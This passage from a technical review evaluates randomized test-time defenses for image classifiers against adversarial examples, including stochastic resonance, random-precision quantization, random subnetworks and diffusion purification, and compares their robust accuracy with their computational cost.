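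| Randomized defense | Prediction time | Reported | Re-measured | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise to the input, then optimizes it | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Optimizes the input with a batch of other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purifies with an energy-based model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The losses of one and two points in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, but neither row shows a gain that would justify the time. If the network alone takes 5 milliseconds, the second defense takes two seconds. The energy-based purifier protects a network that had no robustness, but its 33.7% is far below what an adversarially trained network reaches in a single run.

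Prediction times depend on the hardware and on how well the programmers optimized the code, as Croce and colleagues acknowledge. Better code could eliminate a twofold difference, but probably not a 407-fold one.

### Stochastic resonance

A more recent defense of this type, from *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is much faster. It shifts the image by a few pixels, computes the network's features for each shifted copy, realigns the features and averages them. The name comes from signal processing, where added noise can help recover a signal too weak for a coarse instrument to register. The shifts could be random, but the tested version uses every whole-pixel shift up to d in each direction, which makes (2d + 1)² copies. This version is therefore deterministic, and an attacker knows every shift in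 advance.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-18:

| Attack | Network alone | Defended, attack ignores the shifts | Defended, attack uses every shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |
| Worst result per image over several attacks | 45.9% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| AutoAttack | 44.1% | 49.8% | – |

The authors call the last column the worst case, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy further even though it apparently ignored the shifts. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 49.8%, and the gain over the network alone is at most about six points.

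Even the 49.8% may be too high, because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so many of the images transferred to the defended network may be unaltered. Croce and colleagues ran into this problem with SODEF, the defense based on differential equations. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack images made on the network alone, but 52.2% on APGD images, which the attack kept optimizing to the end.

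The missing entry is the most important, and the computing time it requires is not a good reason to leave it out. PGD with 100 steps took eight times as long in wall-clock time when it used every shift, so an overnight test would take a few days. Because the defense is deterministic, evaluators can run standard AutoAttack without EOT or repeated scoring.

Memory is a weaker obstacle to the attack than Lao and colleagues suggest. For a single ImageNet-sized image, the attack needed 10.6 GB instead of 346 MB, which they describe as a defensive advantage that makes such attacks impractical. But the attacker doesn't have to hold all the shifted copies in memory at once. The defense averages features, so the gradient is a sum with one term per shift. An attacker can compute the average first, find the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and then backpropagate through one shifted copy at a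 time. This takes an extra forward pass per copy but little more memory than an attack on a single copy.

The defense requires modest compute, at least when it processes one image at a time. The measurements below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, under PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Largest shift | Runs | Time in the network | Total time | Peak memory | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 ms | 95 ms | 158 MB | 8.5% |
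| 1 pixel | 9 | 10 ms | 114 ms | 225 MB | 18.4% |
| 2 pixels | 25 | 19 ms | 133 ms | 384 MB | 20.0% |
| 3 pixels | 49 | 28 ms | 158 ms | 650 MB | 21.2% |

Forty-nine runs take only four times as long as one because a single small image leaves most of the processor idle. A busy server fills its processors with other users' images, so its throughput would fall by a factor much closer to 49, and energy per image would rise accordingly. Stopping the repeated runs early in the network takes less computation and worked better here. Averaging after the second block of layers left 24.9% accuracy. These accuracies need some caution because PGD at this budget usually brings an undefended network's accuracy close to zero, but here it was 8.5%.

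The first eight extra runs bought ten points and the next 40 fewer than three. The theory behind the defense suggests a reason. If the attack disturbed each shifted copy in an unrelated way, averaging N copies would shrink the disturbance to 1/√N, or a seventh for 49 copies. If the disturbances are equally large but have an average correlation of ρ, it shrinks only to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

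Lao and colleagues measured correlations from 0.09 to 0.41 in the layers of a different network, a vision transformer, under an attack that used every shift. At ρ = 0.37, typical of the deeper layers, nine copies leave 66% of the disturbance and 49 copies leave 62%. Against an attacker who knows the shifts, then, most of the extra computation may buy very little. (Accuracy on a transformer did keep rising with more shifts, from 11.7% to 25.8%, in a test that varied the strength of PGD.)

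### Random precision and random subnetworks

Some designers have tried to use randomness to reduce computation instead of adding to it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, store one set of weights and, for each prediction, round the weights and activations to a random precision from 4 to 16 bits. They had noticed that adversarial examples made at one precision often fail at another. During training, they pick a random precision for each batch so that the network works at all of them.

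The table compares the method with a full-precision PreActResNet-18 that had the same kind of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Full precision | Random precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, attacker draws its own precision | 51.2% | 65.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the average output of all precisions | 51.2% | 60.1% |
| AutoAttack | 47.2% | 54.6% |
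| Bandits (no gradients) | 59.8% | 71.8% |

The apparent gain shrinks from 14 points to 9 and then to 7 as the attacks improve. AutoAttack was the strongest attack, although the attacker in these tests still drew a precision at random. An obvious next step is to run AutoAttack on the average output. Bandits, a query attack, did poorly, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that gradients are not masked. But random changes of precision would disrupt a query attack whether or not gradients are masked.

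The defense has only 13 possible precisions, so an evaluator can test it like any small randomized ensemble, with ARC and exact scores. The small number also helps a persistent attacker. If all precisions are equally likely, an image that fools the model at just one of them has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions.

Low precision also involves rounding, which can mask gradients. *David and Goliath* (2024) found that zero gradients became more common as precision fell, and concluded that quantization makes gradient masking more likely. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that low precision weakened small changes spread over the whole image but gave no significant protection against adversarial patches, which heavily alter one small area. Patches made on a 32-bit network also worked at 8, 4 and 2 bits. Patches fall outside the usual perturbation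 budget, but an attacker allowed to use them could probably ignore which precision the defense draws.

Random precision saves energy only relative to always running at high precision. Fu and colleagues report that, in simulation, their variable-precision chip is up to 7.58 times as energy-efficient as earlier variable-precision chips running the same networks, so this figure reflects the hardware design rather than the randomness. Drawing uniformly from 4 to 16 bits gives an average of 10 bits, so a network fixed at 4 bits needs less energy on the same chip. Their results also show that narrowing the range toward 4 bits raises efficiency but lowers robustness.

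*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, from the same group, instead switches at random between subnetworks of a large network whose random weights are never trained. A search selects which weights each subnetwork keeps and sets the rest to zero, and different subnetworks keep different shares of the weights. On ImageNet at a budget of 2 levels, one subnetwork with 10.6 million weights scored 40.7% under attack, compared with 37.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 11.2 million.

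The search doesn't train any weights, but on CIFAR-10 it takes about as much computation as adversarial training because both compute seven PGD steps for each image. The subnetwork keeps only 10.6 million weights of a 101-layer network, but the removed weights become zeros scattered through the layers, and ordinary processors still multiply by them. Removing weights in regular blocks would save time, but robustness fell as the blocks became more regular, and Fu and colleagues found no robust subnetworks when they removed whole channels.

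The 40.7% figure is for one fixed subnetwork. Switching between subnetworks is meant to help because attacks transfer poorly between them, but poor transfer did not protect the DVERGE ensemble from ARC.

### Defenses at the same cost

The next table lists these results with others on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column is for one adversarially trained network, run once. Robust accuracy was measured with a strong attack on each defense. The attacks, test images and classifiers differ between rows, so each defense is best compared with its own baseline.

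| Defense | Runs per prediction | Without attack | Robust accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ensemble of four ResNet-18s (BARRE) | 1 | – | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Random precision | 1, at 4 to 16 bits | 82.2% | 54.6% | 47.2% |
| Stochastic resonance | 9 or more | 84.9% | 49.8% | 44.1% |
| One-step DDIM purification | 1 denoising, 1 classifier | 91.8% | 41.4% | 70.7% |
| DiffPure | 100 denoising, 1 classifier | 88.8% | 43.5% | 70.7% |

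The first two defenses need about as much computation per prediction as their baselines, and their gains of three and seven points are the most promising in the table. Both still need to be tested against a second strong attack designed for them. A deterministic ensemble needed four runs to match BARRE's robustness.

Stochastic resonance gains about six points but runs part of the network at least nine times. It is fair to compare it with an adversarially trained network, or an ensemble, that uses as much computation. The same applies to voting over random transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned Imagenette defense ran its network 20 times per prediction and was still far less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

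The long chain of steps in purification is hard to justify, since Li and colleagues lost almost nothing by cutting the DDIM sampler to one step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also cites a purifier designed to work in a single step. Lee and Kim's multi-round defense, by contrast, uses 47 times as much computation as DiffPure for an apparent gain of nine points.

### Plotting accuracy and cost

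Two graphs show most of what a reader needs. The first plots accuracy against computation per prediction, with computation on a logarithmic scale. Each defense appears as two points at the same amount of computation, one for unaltered images and one for attacked images, with error bars. A defense with adjustable settings, such as the number of votes or denoising steps, appears as two curves. Measured latency belongs beside the graph, along with the hardware used and the number of images processed at once.

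The second graph plots robust accuracy against gradient evaluations per image, with one curve per attack. If the lowest curve is still falling at the right-hand edge, the attack used too few evaluations. Readers who expect attackers with limited budgets can also look up the accuracy at the budget they expect.

One defense dominates another if it is at least as accurate both on unaltered images and under attack, uses no more compute, and is strictly better on at least one of these three measures. The comparison has to use the same images and threat model, and the differences should exceed the sampling error. A mixture of two defenses can also dominate a third. Suppose one defense uses 1 unit of compute and has 50% robust accuracy, and another uses 101 units and has 56%. Choosing between them by a coin toss uses 51 units on average and gives at least 53% robust accuracy, so a third defense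 that uses 51 units and has 52% is not worth running unless it is more accurate on unaltered images or its latency has to be constant.

Robust accuracy is the least certain of the three measures, especially for a randomized defense, because a better attack is likely to lower its score more than an adversarially trained network's. If the randomized defense is ahead, its place on the graph could therefore change when a better attack is found. If the deterministic network is already ahead on all three measures, a better attack on the randomized defense can only widen that lead.
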